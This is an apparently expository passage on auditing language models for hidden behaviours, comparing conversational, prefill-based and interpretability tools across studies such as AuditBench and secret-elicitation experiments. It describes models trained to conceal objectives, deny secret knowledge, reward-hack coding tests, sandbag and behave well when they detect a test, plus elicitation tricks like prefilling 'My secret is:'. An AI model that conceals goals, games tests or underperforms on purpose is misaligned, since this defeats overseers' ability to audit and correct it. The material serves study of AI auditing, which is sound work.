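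Astra also raised many false or trivial alarms. It listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 audits of unflawed models. Of the reports that the researchers could check, 60% failed a test the researchers had set in advance. Most of those described real but small effects, but 15% of the checkable reports described something the researchers couldn't find in the model. A hospital can therefore use an audit like this to decide where to look, but a reported problem isn't evidence of a fault until someone confirms it with further queries.

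The prompt had named the three kinds of flaw, and a script written to look for them found all 24. The groups with underestimated risks also contained at least 6% of patients. A rule that applies to one application in 100,000 would be much harder to find this way, so the experiment doesn't refute the argument about rare triggers.

### Getting a model to reveal what it hides

A language model can hide things more actively than a stroke model can. Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them what to look for. The objective was reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training by exploiting flaws in how the score works. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. With only four teams, it is difficult to separate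 the effect of a team's access from that of its skill or luck.

Later researchers therefore replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can repeat an audit many times. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use secret information but deny having it. One gave hints about a secret word. Another followed encoded instructions. The third tailored its answers to a user of one sex but claimed to have no information about the user's sex.

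A smaller language model then had to guess the secret. It was told what kind of secret to look for, but was given only one exchange at a time. The most effective technique did not require access to the tested model's internals. The researchers wrote the beginning of that model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and let the model finish it. They also got the model to write the user's next message, which it had not learned to censor. These techniques revealed the encoded instruction or the user's sex in more than 90% of cases.

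The logit lens and sparse autoencoders also helped with these two secrets, but less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse to answer without first retrieving the secret, so its activations may not contain it. None of the techniques worked well when the auditor asked directly for the secret word, though completing the model's answer worked better when the researchers asked in another language.

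In an earlier version of the experiment, the internal tools had looked much better at finding the secret word. That version's training data consisted almost entirely of conversations related to the secret, which left unusually clear traces in the activations. When the researchers mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation, the advantage shrank.

AuditBench, a larger comparison, contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or inventing citations about AI safety. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right. The agent did this 16 times for each combination of model and tool set.

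The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It had another language model write the beginnings of many texts, which the audited model then continued outside the usual conversation format. A similar tool for writing the user's messages reached 53.2%, and one for starting the model's answers reached 51.6%. None of these tools reads the model's activations.

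How much internal tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model. The tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. The tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. On models given the stronger training against confessing, the agent did slightly worse with the tools than with conversation alone.

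Some tools found relevant evidence that the agent failed to use. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that produced the expected answers only for the known test cases. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In other cases, a tool misled the agent. Honesty steering, which adds to a model's activations a direction associated with honest answers, often made models confess to faults they did not have and reduced the success rate to 22.3%.

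But access to internals sometimes made a large difference. One model was biased against AI regulation, and the agent discovered this through conversation alone in 1 of 16 attempts. It succeeded in 8 attempts with a sparse autoencoder and in 14 with an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. With the best tools that didn't use internals, it succeeded in 15, so access to internals was useful but not necessary in this case either.

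Sheshadri and colleagues report that in a 2025 experiment by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. A model that hides an ability in this way produces few outputs that would reveal it to an auditor.

The outside tools in these experiments also require more access than most outsiders have. An applicant who writes to a lender's chatbot can't choose the first words of its reply or have it write her next message. An auditor limited to an ordinary chat window can't use the methods that worked best. These results therefore support giving auditors more ways to query a model, even where they don't support access to its weights.

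### Planted rules and natural behaviour

Researchers plant rules in models so they can tell whether an auditor has found the right answer. But the way they plant a rule can make a tool look better or worse than it would on an ordinary model.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 80 of Pando's models that had learned to answer without giving reasons. The original training had damaged the models' ability to converse normally and made their written reasoning easy to distinguish from an unmodified Gemma model's. The researchers retrained the models with the same hidden rules using a less damaging method. The logit lens became more helpful in the models that regained more of their general ability. This is only a correlation, but some of the logit lens's poor results in Pando may be due to the damage from the original training.

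Wang and colleagues also trained models with medical biases, such as recommending low doses for Asian patients or aggressive treatment for young ones. They compared an auditor that could only question the models with auditors that also had one of three internal tools. All three tools helped with the bias about Asian patients, but one of them, honesty steering, made the auditor less successful with the bias about young patients. Questioning alone worked better on models that mentioned the bias more often in their written reasoning, as one would expect from the elicitation confounder.

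Planted behaviour can also be too easy to detect. If a model has a secret word, an auditor can look for a concept that is active in the network but absent from the conversation. Ordinary mistakes are harder to find this way because their cause is usually already in the text. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested internal tools on behaviour that nobody had planted.

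One automated system looks for surprising answers and then edits the prompt to find out what caused them. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function that generates random numbers in 26 of 30 attempts. When the system renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the misleading names had caused most of the errors. A full investigation costs about one or two dollars and requires no access to the model's internals.

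The researchers then showed Claude Opus 4.8 the original conversation and asked whether a particular edit would change the model's behaviour. Opus could also use a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences. None of these tools improved its predictions for Gemma 3 27B or the smaller Qwen3 8B. The researchers got the same result when they replaced Opus with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and when they had another AI system spend a night improving how Opus used the tools.

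The tools usually identified both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. The tool that writes sentences stated such a connection for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Pando similarly found that many tools show what a model represents but not what it uses.

Karvonen and colleagues let Opus read activations but not change them, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment whose result Opus had to predict. The negative result therefore applies only to tools that read activations. A researcher who could switch parts of the network on and off might have done better.

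A model might also be able to use its own internals to predict its behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how edits would affect their own answers and each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as that model predicted its own, so the researchers found no sign that either had private information about itself. Li, Guo and colleagues, who had asked different questions, did find such signs. Training made both models much better at these predictions, but they could have learned this from the examples alone.

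### Uses other than prediction

Interpretability researchers can reply that most of these experiments test only whether understanding a model helps people predict its decisions. Barez and colleagues describe the field's aims as evaluating, predicting and controlling what models do. A developer who knows that a lender's model penalises certain postcodes may still need to know which parts of the network produce the penalty to remove it without damaging the rest. An interpretability tool might help with that even if it doesn't help anyone predict the next refusal. None of the comparisons above tests whether an account of the model's internals makes such repairs more reliable.

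Some questions also can't be settled by testing the model's behavior. An auditor may want to know whether a model behaved well only because it classified the situation as a test, even though its written output never mentioned one. The auditor can't remove the cues that led to this from the prompt if nobody knows what they are. Karvonen and colleagues point out that Anthropic has used tools that examine a model's internals on questions of this kind for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5. But nobody can check the answers directly, so it is hard to know how far to trust them. If a tool fails on questions with known answers, that is a reason to trust it less on these.

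Another reply is that internal tools don't have to be right every time if they suggest ideas that people can test by other means. For example, the tool that writes sentences about activations helped researchers explain why a model had answered an English prompt in Russian. Some of the model's training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language. Karvonen and colleagues found that Opus could have guessed the cause in each of four published cases like this from a description of the behaviour, though four cases are too few to show how often such guesses would succeed. An auditor with a list of plausible guesses would still have to test them one by one, and a tool that puts the right one near the top could save much of that work.

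The tools may also improve. Zhong and colleagues want new circuit methods that examine how a model computes its answer, not just what it represents. They also argue that tools that fail on small models with simple rules are unlikely to succeed on harder ones. That is a reasonable default, but the damaged models in Pando show that a simplified test can be harder than the real task in some respects. The largest model audited in these comparisons has 70 billion parameters, so the comparisons provide no direct evidence about the most advanced systems. Barez and colleagues say it isn't clear whether current mechanistic methods can deal with the failures that outside tests miss.
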